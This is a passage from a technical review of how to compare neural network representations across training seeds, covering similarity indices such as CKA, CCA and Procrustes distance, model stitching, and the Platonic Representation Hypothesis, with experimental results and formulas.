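Early comparisons of networks trained from different seeds came to opposite conclusions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of units with the same span. Two groups, one from each network, match if every unit in each group is nearly a weighted sum of the units in the other. "Nearly" means that the error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the norm of the unit's activation vector. To find the largest match, they started with all the units of both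 layers and repeatedly deleted any unit that the remaining units of the other layer couldn't reconstruct this closely, until none were left to delete.

Wang and colleagues trained five copies each of several image classifiers. In most convolutional layers, very few units remained after the deletions, and in deep networks the share was almost zero. The share was higher in layers near the input and the output, which they attributed to the copies receiving the same images and being trained toward the same correct answers. They left open whether the networks had really learned different things or whether subspace matching was the wrong measure.

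Their criterion is strict. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the other network has to account for at least 91% of a unit's squared length, and a unit that reaches 85% counts as a complete failure. Each deletion also leaves the other side with fewer units for reconstructing its own. Two layers could therefore share all their strong directions and still have no match, if every unit mixes a shared direction with one that the other layer lacks.

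Kornblith and colleagues found evidence of such a mixture. In the 64-unit last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, two networks trained from different initializations agreed mainly on about 10 directions, the same as the number of classes. This fits Li and colleagues' report of shared low-dimensional subspaces and doesn't contradict Wang's result.

Kornblith and colleagues also proved that indices like CCA cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose we compare two layers of 512 units on 500 inputs. Each unit produces a list of 500 numbers, and weighted sums of 512 such lists can normally reproduce any list of 500 numbers. The two layers therefore have the same span, and CCA scores them as identical even if one of the networks has never been trained. Convolutional layers often meet this condition because they have more units than experimenters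 have images.

Their main test was less demanding than Wang's. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different initializations and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer of another. They reasoned that with a good index, this would be the layer at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, a random guess would be right about 11% of the time.

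| Index | Correct layer picked |
|---|---|
| CCA (two versions) | 1.4% and 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA (two versions) | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

(Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance that weighted sums of the other layer's units can explain.)

The advantage did not carry over to transformers trained to translate English into German. Every index did far better than chance on these networks, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places where the researchers recorded activations. On the direct outputs of the attention and MLP steps, PWCCA identified the right layer 96.1% of the time, against 86.0% for linear CKA.

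The test is also limited as evidence about the effect of seeds. It shows that changing the seed alters a layer less, by CKA, than moving to another depth does, but both differences could be large.

### Checking the indices against behaviour

Kornblith's test gives an index a higher score for finding that networks from different seeds are alike, so using the winning index to show that seeds make little difference is partly circular. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, began with the same assumption, then found a way to avoid it.

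The first comparison was between 12-layer BERT models pretrained from different seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, it was closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers a few steps away in its own network, such as 4 or 10. The Procrustes distance gave a result in between, with two layers of the same network differing more than the same layer did across seeds only when they were at least four or five steps apart.

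The next test reversed the ranking that had put CKA first. The researchers took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components, weakest first, until the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer of a model trained from a different random seed was. They also trained a probe on the layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On the intact layer, the probe was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

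| Index | Components deleted before the damage exceeds a change of seed | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Removing directions from a BERT representation lowered CKA by more than a change of seed did only when about 23 of the 768 directions were left. Two BERT models with a high CKA could therefore differ in a great deal of usable information.

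Ding and colleagues then tested whether an index tracks differences in behaviour, without assuming that networks trained from different seeds should look alike. One experiment used 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs that expose models relying on shared words. For each index, the researchers computed the rank correlation between a copy's distance from the most accurate copy and the gap in accuracy between the two. The correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. The indices used activations from ordinary sentences, yet they partly tracked a difference that appeared only on unusual ones. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed, which had looked like a flaw, corresponded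 to real differences between the networks.

When the pretraining seed also varied, no index performed well. The correlations for accuracy were between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test with antonyms and between 0.03 and 0.12 on a test with numbers.

### How a score can mislead

CKA's trouble with deleted components comes from how it weights them. In a simple example, two layers each have 100 uncorrelated units. One unit in each layer has length 10 and behaves identically in both networks, while the other 99 have length 1 and are unrelated across the networks. Almost exactly half of each layer's variance is therefore unrelated to the other layer. Linear CKA is still 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, because it weights each pair of units by the product of their variances, so the strong unit dominates. CCA gives 0.01, since only one of the 100 correlations is above zero. The normalized Procrustes distance is 1.0,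 the middle of its range, which seems the fairest description of this pair.

Elhage and colleagues found coordinates with extreme values in the residual stream of real transformers, so a few coordinates could dominate CKA there too. A few unusual inputs can also dominate it. If one input produces much larger activations in both layers than the other inputs do, its entry dominates both $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ and pushes CKA towards 1. If its activations are that large in only one layer, it can lower CKA.

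CKA can also change when the function a network computes does not. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated ReLU units of equal size, the rescaling symmetry makes it possible to multiply one unit's activity by ten without changing the network's function. The linear CKA between the old layer and the new one is then 0.20, and it approaches 0.1 as the factor grows. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce such extreme rescalings, but the example shows that a low CKA doesn't prove that two networks compute different things.

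The number of inputs matters for CKA as well. If we fill two layers of $p$ units with independent random numbers, their linear CKA on $n$ inputs is about

$$\frac{p}{p+n}.$$

With 1,000 units, CKA is 0.09 for 10,000 inputs and 0.5 for 1,000 inputs, even though the layers are unrelated. This happens because every input has a large inner product with itself in both layers, so the diagonals of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ always agree. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise lists spurious similarity among CKA's known biases, and notes that recording only some of the units distorts both CKA and SVCCA.

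Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between differently initialized networks rose towards 1 as they widened the layers from 4 to 4,096 channels. We would expect this if wide networks have room for all the useful features. But the number of units grew while the set of test images stayed the same, so part of the rise could be due to bias.

Leaving out the diagonal entries removes much of the problem, which is particularly important when the networks differ in size. It can't remove all of it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, a formula whose average over random samples of inputs and units equals the true value. They propose a distance that has one. If $S(X,Y)$ is the inner product of the two similarity matrices before CKA's normalization, averaged over pairs of inputs,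 their distance is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=S(X,X)+S(Y,Y)-2\,S(X,Y).$$

The estimator skips every term that compares an input or a unit with itself. Its error depends roughly on $1/n+1/p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the number of units. Adding inputs therefore eventually stops helping if there are few units, and Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the two numbers about equal. The drawback is that the distance, unlike CKA, changes when a whole layer becomes more active.

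Every index so far except nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on linear relationships or on distances in the original coordinates. If one network stores a quantity along a line and another stores it along a curve, these indices can show a difference even though both networks encode the same information. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) therefore trained an invertible neural network to map the activations of one BERT onto those of another. To test the method, they transformed BERT activations with a random invertible network and tried to recover the mapping. Their method left an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.14 to 1.09 for the linear methods. This test favours their method, because the mapping to be recovered was itself an invertible network. Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, they found that early layers generally varied less than late ones,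 and that attention weights varied less than activations.

A sufficiently flexible map can make almost any two layers look alike. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found this effect among linear methods. It compared 35 vision models from several design families and tested how well each index separated pairs within a family from pairs across families. The separation score fell as the maps became more flexible, from 3.59 for a method that pairs up units to 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for unrestricted linear regression. RSA, which doesn't fit a map, scored 3.95. The experiment varied designs and training methods but not the seed, though the same loss of contrast could hide differences between seeds.

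### Recent benchmarks

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of indices in *ReSi*, a benchmark with 24 indices, 14 network designs and six tests. Two of the tests concern seeds directly. For each design and dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their seed, used every index to compare the last hidden layers of all 45 pairs, and checked whether less similar pairs also differed more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. For some designs, including the language model SmolLM2, all ten started from one pretrained model, so the seed affected only the fine-tuning.

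No index performed best for every type of network. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The rarely used Jaccard overlap performed best for vision models. Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard overlap for predicting differences in individual outputs in vision, and distance correlation, a close relative of CKA, for doing so in language.

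Even the good correlations were moderate. For BERT models classifying film reviews, the correlation with differences in output was 0.54 for Jaccard overlap, 0.51 for distance correlation and 0.48 for CKA. For PWCCA it was −0.32, so pairs that PWCCA scored as more similar tended to differ more in their outputs. Small differences between indices mean little because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks, and one unusual network affects nine pairs.

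One reason for the modest results may be that these indices compare one layer at a time. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers. For each layer, they construct a random walk over the inputs that is more likely to step to inputs the layer represents similarly. They multiply the walks of several layers into one, then compare two networks' combined walks with CKA or distance correlation. For SmolLM2, this raised the best correlation with differences in output from 0.57 to 0.74. On Ding's difficult BERT models, with both seeds varying, it gave 0.41 for the antonym test, up from a single-layer best of 0.24, and 0.20 for the number test, up from 0.12.

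The combined method brought no improvement for ResNets, and on BERT's outputs in ReSi it reached only 0.40, below several older indices. Layers spread over the whole network worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for individual outputs. Someone with a new pair of networks wouldn't know in advance which layers to use.

### Which index for which question

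| Question about two seeds | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do the layers contain the same linearly readable information? | CCA or linear regression, with many more inputs than units | Faint noise counts as much as strong signals in CCA |
| Which layers correspond? | Linear CKA for convolutional networks; several indices for transformers | High scores despite large differences in weaker directions |
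| Is the geometry the same, including moderately strong directions? | Procrustes distance | Sensitive to rescaled units |
| Do the same inputs lie close together? | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Small changes can swap neighbours |
| Are the networks likely to behave differently? | CKA or distance correlation for language, Jaccard overlap for vision | Only moderate correlation with behaviour |

Using several indices is safer than relying on one, and disagreement between them helps show what two layers have in common. For instance, two layers with high CKA and low CCA probably share their high-variance directions and little else. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly argues that a rise in one index doesn't show that every aspect of the geometry has become more alike.

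A score of 0.9 also means little without other scores to compare it with. Random or untrained networks of the same size show how much similarity arises without learning, and scores between neighbouring layers of one network give a sense of scale. The seed comparisons above have no baseline of repeated runs from the same initial weights, so they measure the combined effect of everything that differed between the runs.

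## Model stitching: joining one network's layers to another's

Model stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into the late layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. It tests what the rest of a network does with a layer's output, which a similarity index doesn't measure. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids often came close to the accuracy of the original networks. This could happen even with networks that had learned different tasks, if they were joined near the input.

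### The procedure

Take two trained networks A and B of the same design, and choose a layer $\ell$ at which to join them.

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Keep A's layers up to $\ell$ and B's layers after $\ell$.
3. Put a small map $s$ between them that turns A's activations into inputs for B's later layers.
4. Train only $s$, usually on the data and the loss that the original networks trained on.
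5. Measure the joined network's error on test data and subtract B's own error.

The result is the stitching penalty, which Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define as

$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s}\,L\big(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le\ell}\big)-L(B),$$

where $\circ$ means that the part on the right runs first. If B gets 5% of the test images wrong and the joined network gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that A's early layers serve B's late layers at least as well as B's own early layers do. The penalty for joining B's early layers to A's late ones can be quite different.

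The map is usually a matrix plus a constant vector. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid over the image, with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. The map applies the same matrix at every position, so it can mix channels but can't move information between positions. For a layer with 64 channels, the map has 4,160 parameters, compared with about 11 million in ResNet-18, the classifier used in many of these experiments. In a transformer, the map applies the same matrix to every token.

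A map is necessary because connecting A directly to B would fail even if the two networks differed only in the order of their units. When Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of small ten-layer classifiers (Tiny-10) without a map, the cross-entropy between the joined network's outputs and B's averaged 6.99. This is worse than the 2.30 that a network would score by giving all ten classes equal probability.

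But the map must also be weak, because a large enough network in its place could learn the task by itself from almost any activations, and the result would reveal nothing about A. Bansal and colleagues illustrated this by retraining all the layers after the joint. The retrained network could do well even when its early layers had never been trained, so its accuracy didn't show whether they had learned anything.

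Every stitching experiment needs an untrained front network as a control. In Bansal's experiments, this control had a high penalty at late layers but a low one at the first few. Early layers with random weights still preserve much of the information in the image, and the stitching map can convert it into a form the later layers can use. A low penalty near the input is therefore weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing.

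### Two seeds, and two training methods

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations and stitched each pair at many depths. They tested ResNet-18 at three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. The penalty was close to zero throughout and never exceeded about 3 percentage points. It also stayed low when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that almost any two networks from the same training procedure can be stitched at every layer, a property they call stitching connectivity.

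The researchers also stitched together networks trained by different methods. Self-supervised networks learn their features from unlabelled images, and only a final linear classifier uses labels. When they stitched several of these to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, all with the ResNet-50 design, the penalty was at most about 5 points. In a smaller version of this experiment on CIFAR-10, the largest penalty was 3 points, even though CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

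Bansal and colleagues trust the stitching penalty more than CKA here. Adding 1,000 units with random activity to a layer would lower CKA, but the stitching map could give those units zero weight. The penalty also shows which of two layers is more useful. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. Early layers from a wide network likewise improved a narrow one, but the reverse swap didn't help.

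### Fitting the map to the activations

A researcher can also find the map without using the labels or B's later layers. Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the activations of A and B at the joint. Least squares gives the matrix $S$ that minimizes the average squared distance between $Sa(x)$ and $b(x)$.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared this least-squares map with one trained on the task, using networks that differed in both initial weights and data order. On ResNet-20, the task-trained map nearly always preserved B's accuracy. Its worst result, 80% of B's accuracy, came from joining the networks right after the first convolution. The least-squares map did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

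They also stitched larger networks, of the Inception design, that label 40 attributes of celebrity faces.

| Front network | Map | Lowest accuracy at any joint, relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different initialization | Least squares | 98.7% |
| Same task, different initialization | Task-trained | 99.8% |
| ImageNet classifier | Least squares | 93.5% |
| ImageNet classifier | Task-trained | 97.0% |

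These figures are inflated because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already reaches 87.6% of B's accuracy. The network with the ImageNet front, at 97.0%, keeps only about three quarters of B's improvement over that baseline, while the network stitched from two initializations, at 99.8%, keeps nearly all of it.

The least-squares map does worse because it weights errors only by their size, so it mainly fits the directions in which B's activations vary most, even if B's later layers hardly use them. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited both maps to 4, 8 or 16 directions, the task-trained map did better, so the directions with the most variation weren't always the most useful.

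### How stitching error relates to similarity indices

If the least-squares map fits well, stitching has to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error that remains after the best fit,

$$\varepsilon=\min_S\ \mathbb E\,\lVert S\,a(x)-b(x)\rVert^2,$$

and suppose that B's later layers never magnify a difference between two inputs by more than a factor $\kappa$. The joined network's output then differs from B's by at most $\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, as a root-mean-square average. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, use this to bound the joined network's squared-error loss. Their bound can be written as

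$$L_{\text{stitched}}\le\big(\sqrt{L_B}+\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2.$$

With $L_B=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.04$ and $\kappa=1$, the joined loss is at most 0.09. If $\kappa$ is 10, the limit rises to 4.41, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Deep networks can greatly magnify small differences, so the bound is useful mainly for explaining why good fits help, not for predicting actual penalties.

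The remaining error $\varepsilon$ depends on how well the two layers' principal components overlap. With $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the components of A and B, as in the formula for CKA, and $\mu_j$ for the variance of B's components,

$$\varepsilon=\sum_j\mu_j\Big(1-\sum_i\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2\Big).$$

Insulla and colleagues describe this overlap as a form of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Unlike CKA, the overlap doesn't depend on how strong the components are in A. In the earlier example of two layers that share only one strong unit, CKA is 0.99, but even the best linear map from A misses about half of B's variance. So a high CKA doesn't guarantee that stitching will work.

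A small $\varepsilon$ leads to a low penalty when $\kappa$ is moderate, but the penalty can also be low when $\varepsilon$ is large, because B's later layers may be insensitive to the directions that fit badly.

Insulla and colleagues also prove that stitching can't reveal anything about B if the only layer after the stitching map is a linear output layer. The map and that layer together form a linear classifier on A's activations, and training the map normally finds the best such classifier, whatever B has learned.

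### Joining layers that don't correspond

If a low penalty means two layers are alike, layers from very different depths should have a high penalty. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with between 10 and 18 layers on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks, joining every block of one network to every block of the other. They expected each block to work well only with its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

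A late block of network A could feed almost any earlier block of network B, and the joined network's accuracy was close to 90%, about the same as that of the original networks. Joining an early block to a much later one worked poorly. Most attempts to join blocks with an untrained network also failed, so the map between the blocks wasn't simply learning the task.

A joined network of this kind passes an image through almost all of A and then most of B. Its accuracy shows that the activations B receives still contain information about the class. A's late layers may still carry a detailed description of the image, which the map converts into what B's early layers normally receive. Or the map may produce activations that B never has on real images but that still lead to the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues suspected the second explanation, but their measurements of the distance between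 stitched and normal activations were inconclusive.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) shows that a stitched network can be accurate even when the map doesn't reproduce the usual activations of network B, which supplies the later layers. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish B's normal activations from unusual ones, then applied it to the stitched activations. When the maps were trained on the task, the detector could usually separate stitched from normal activations almost perfectly. The main exception was early layers joined to their counterparts. In the vision transformers, and towards the end of the ResNets, even corresponding layers from two seeds needed unusual activations. The detector may also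 react to harmless deviations, so these results don't prove that B's later layers work abnormally in the stitched network.

Balogh and Jelasity also used stitching in Kornblith's test, which matches layers between networks trained from different random seeds. They added an easier version that compares layers within a single network, where each layer's best match should be itself. The table shows how often each method found the right layer.

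| Method | ResNet, same network | ResNet, other seed | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained map, by accuracy | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Least-squares map, by accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Least-squares map, by remaining error | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

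When the map was trained on the task, a layer's best match was often a different layer, although the correct map from the layer to itself, which changes nothing, was available. This test is somewhat harsh, since tiny differences determine the best match when many joints reach nearly full accuracy. But accuracy then hardly distinguishes between the candidates, which is also the problem with using it to measure similarity.

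### Joining networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks known to rely on different features. Using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, they trained one classifier to recognize the digit and another to recognize the colour, varying the other feature at random each time. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. Wherever they joined the two networks, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

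The colour network might still have passed on the shape of the digit without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the map on plain coloured images with no digits. The late layers came from an ordinary digit classifier that was trained only on greyscale images and got 99.0% of digits right by itself. The joined network got 100% of the colours right at every joint.

This works because a trained classifier's activations tend to form a cluster for each class. The map only has to move the red cluster to where B's later layers output "0", the green cluster to where they output "1", and so on. In a layer without a grid of positions, a matrix plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, provided the centres span nine dimensions.

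Stitching can reach high accuracy even with random clusters. Smith and colleagues replaced A's activations with artificial ones, a random vector for each class plus some noise, and stitched them into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two stitching points, 96.6% at the third and 100% at the rest. By comparison, the classifier gets 76.1% of real photos right. In a similar experiment on digits, accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters.

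They also stitched a digit classifier to itself after shifting every label by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The map learned to send each digit to its shifted label with almost no loss of accuracy, especially at later joints. A and B were the same network, yet the map did not match the meaning of their activations.

They also joined an image classifier to the last layer of a birdsong classifier. The combination classified 88.4% of photos from ten classes correctly, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own recordings. This is less surprising than it seems because only the linear output layer came after the joint. By Insulla's argument, the experiment mostly tests whether a linear classifier can classify the photos from the image network's activations. Accuracy was 75.6% when the joint was one block earlier, and only 15.4% at the first joint.

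Most of these experiments train the map on a task that B never learned, which Bansal and colleagues didn't do. The first colour experiment is closer to their procedure because both networks can already solve the task used to train the map. Networks trained on the same data from different seeds are more likely to use the same information than a colour network and a digit network are, but a low penalty can't confirm that they do. For example, if Ding and colleagues had stitched two of their fine-tuned BERT copies together using ordinary sentences, they could easily have missed that one relied more on shared words than the other.

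### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a repair that takes account of the differences between images that a network ignores. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps until the new image $x'$ produces almost the same activations in A at the joint. They then train the map on the new images, with B's own output on $x'$ as the target:

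$$\min_s\ \mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le\ell}(x'))),\,B(x')\big)\Big],\qquad A_{\le\ell}(x')\approx A_{\le\ell}(x).$$

They test the joined network on real images. The map's input is nearly the same for $x'$ as for $x$, so the main difference from ordinary stitching is that the target is $B(x')$ instead of $B(x)$.

Suppose A responds only to a digit's shape and B only to the background colour. If $x$ is a 3 on a red background, $x'$ can have any background colour, because A doesn't respond to colour. B's output depends on the new colour, so the map can't learn a consistent relation between A's activations and B's outputs, and the joined network fails on real images. If A and B are insensitive to the same things, B responds to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and the map still works. Using the correct class of $x$ as the target would hide this difference, because the class stays the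 same however B responds to $x'$.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. They joined one classifier's late layers to four kinds of front network: the classifier itself, a network from another initialization, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images where coloured pixels gave away the class. To compare the joined network with B, they used a score that also takes confidence into account. If $g$ and $h$ are the two networks' lists of class probabilities for an image, the score is

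$$\frac{g^\top h}{\max(g^\top g,\;h^\top h)},$$

which is 1 for identical probabilities and close to 0 when the networks are confident about different classes.

With ordinary stitching, all four fronts agreed closely with B at deep layers, even the one that relied on coloured pixels. The new method quickly reduced that front's agreement to chance level. The self-supervised front lost less agreement, and the front from another initialization lost even less, though still more than B's own front did. So two networks trained on the same images from different initializations seem to differ in what they ignore, and the ordinary penalty doesn't reveal this difference.

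The size of this difference also depends on the training method. Pairs of networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to cause mistakes) agreed more than any other pairs. The new method largely stopped the map from using clues that neither network had learned, such as coloured pixels added only during the map's training.

The repair uses adjusted images that start as noise, and B has never trained on anything like them. Part of the lost agreement could therefore come from erratic responses to strange images and might not matter on photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their scores against, and they tested only image classifiers.

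### What a low penalty between two seeds establishes

Suppose networks A and B are trained from different seeds, and connecting A's early layers to B's later layers through a simple map at a middle layer lowers accuracy by one percentage point. If untrained early layers fail when connected at the same layer, then A's activations contain the information needed for the task, and B's later layers can use it after the simple map.

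The map can mix units freely, so the two layers' units need not match one to one. Csiszárik and colleagues pushed most of the map's entries to zero to test whether pairing individual units would be enough. Once 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, the least-squares map's accuracy dropped sharply. The task-trained map lost less accuracy, but they still concluded that the relationship between the layers is usually more complex than a one-to-one pairing. Stitching can also work when the layers' geometry differs. When they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA, CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed almost the same.

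A low penalty also doesn't show that the two networks compute their answers in the same way. The joined network leaves out A's later layers, so the result doesn't measure how A uses its own activations. Stitching in the other direction includes those layers, but the map can again give them activations they never normally receive. A least-squares map gives stronger evidence, because a good fit keeps the inputs to the later layers close to normal.

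A high penalty can also be misleading, because training may have failed to find a good map. When Csiszárik and colleagues started the task-trained map from 50 random settings, some runs got stuck at poor accuracy, while starting from the least-squares solution worked consistently well. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-trained stitching suitable for showing that two layers are not functionally similar. If a map that can use any helpful signal still fails after careful training, B's later layers probably can't use what A provides.

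## Do networks converge on one geometry?

Similarity indices and stitching compare networks two at a time. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the more ambitious proposal that networks converge on one geometry, or arrangement of their inputs, as they become more capable. They proposed that this happens even across different designs, training objectives and kinds of data, because the networks all model the same world. The name compares data such as photographs and sentences to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

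Huh and colleagues use "geometry" to mean the table of inner products between a layer's activations for every pair of inputs, which CKA also compares. Rotating the layer's activations doesn't change this table, so the hypothesis does not cover which unit or direction responds to what.

### The evidence and the proposed causes

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an input's closest neighbours that two models have in common. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks were more alike than models that did badly. The researchers then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and checked whether the two kinds of model had the same neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

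The agreement was still low, reaching about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the networks are strongly aligned, with noise explaining the gap, or poorly aligned.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that can do many tasks. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, and the paper predicts that this preference is stronger in larger models.

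They also worked out an idealized case, in which a network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough capacity and data, its inner products become

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together. If every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones, these probabilities are equal for images and sentences, and so are the two geometries. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so the condition fails in practice. More detailed captions did bring the models closer together.

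The question about seeds is narrower, because two runs that differ only in seed share their design, objective and data. They could have the same geometry even if vision and language models never do. If the hypothesis held exactly, the seed could affect little more than how a layer's geometry is rotated. But the evidence for it comes from models that differ in many ways at once, so it can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the seed.

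### How width and depth inflate the scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models would look more alike even if they weren't. One is that CKA is biased towards high scores, and the bias grows with the ratio of units to inputs. Some of the models in this comparison had eight times as many units as inputs, a ratio at which two layers of random numbers would have a CKA of 0.89. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, however wide the layers are.

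The other reason is depth, because researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect, but deeper models still tend to get higher maximum scores by chance.

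A permutation test corrects for both:

1. Compute the index for every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Compute the highest score again, and repeat with a few hundred different shuffles.
4. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of these scores exceed, and report

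$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

Shuffling changes only which caption is paired with which image, leaving each model's geometry, width and number of layers intact. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models also matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The remaining correlation of 0.45 doesn't rule out some global convergence, but the correction removes most of the evidence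 for it.

### Shared neighbours, different distances

CKA uses the numerical similarities between all pairs of inputs, while nearest-neighbour overlap uses only which inputs are close neighbours. The two measures therefore differ both in which pairs they cover and in whether they use numerical values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, from September 2026, separates these two differences. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, as a global counterpart to neighbour overlap. For 1,024 inputs the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

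After the same permutation correction, tree overlap also rose with model ability. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. To bring distances back in, the researchers gave each shared link or neighbour pair a weight of

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{t}\Big),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its normalized lengths in the two models and a smaller $t$ demands closer agreement. At $t=0.1$, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. At $t=0.01$, it reduces the weight to almost nothing.

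| Strictness $t$ | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores necessarily fall as the requirement gets stricter, and agreement to within 1% is a demanding standard for a vision model and a language model. The improvement with model ability also flattened out, which is more informative. Models increasingly group the same inputs together, but the distances between those inputs match much less closely.

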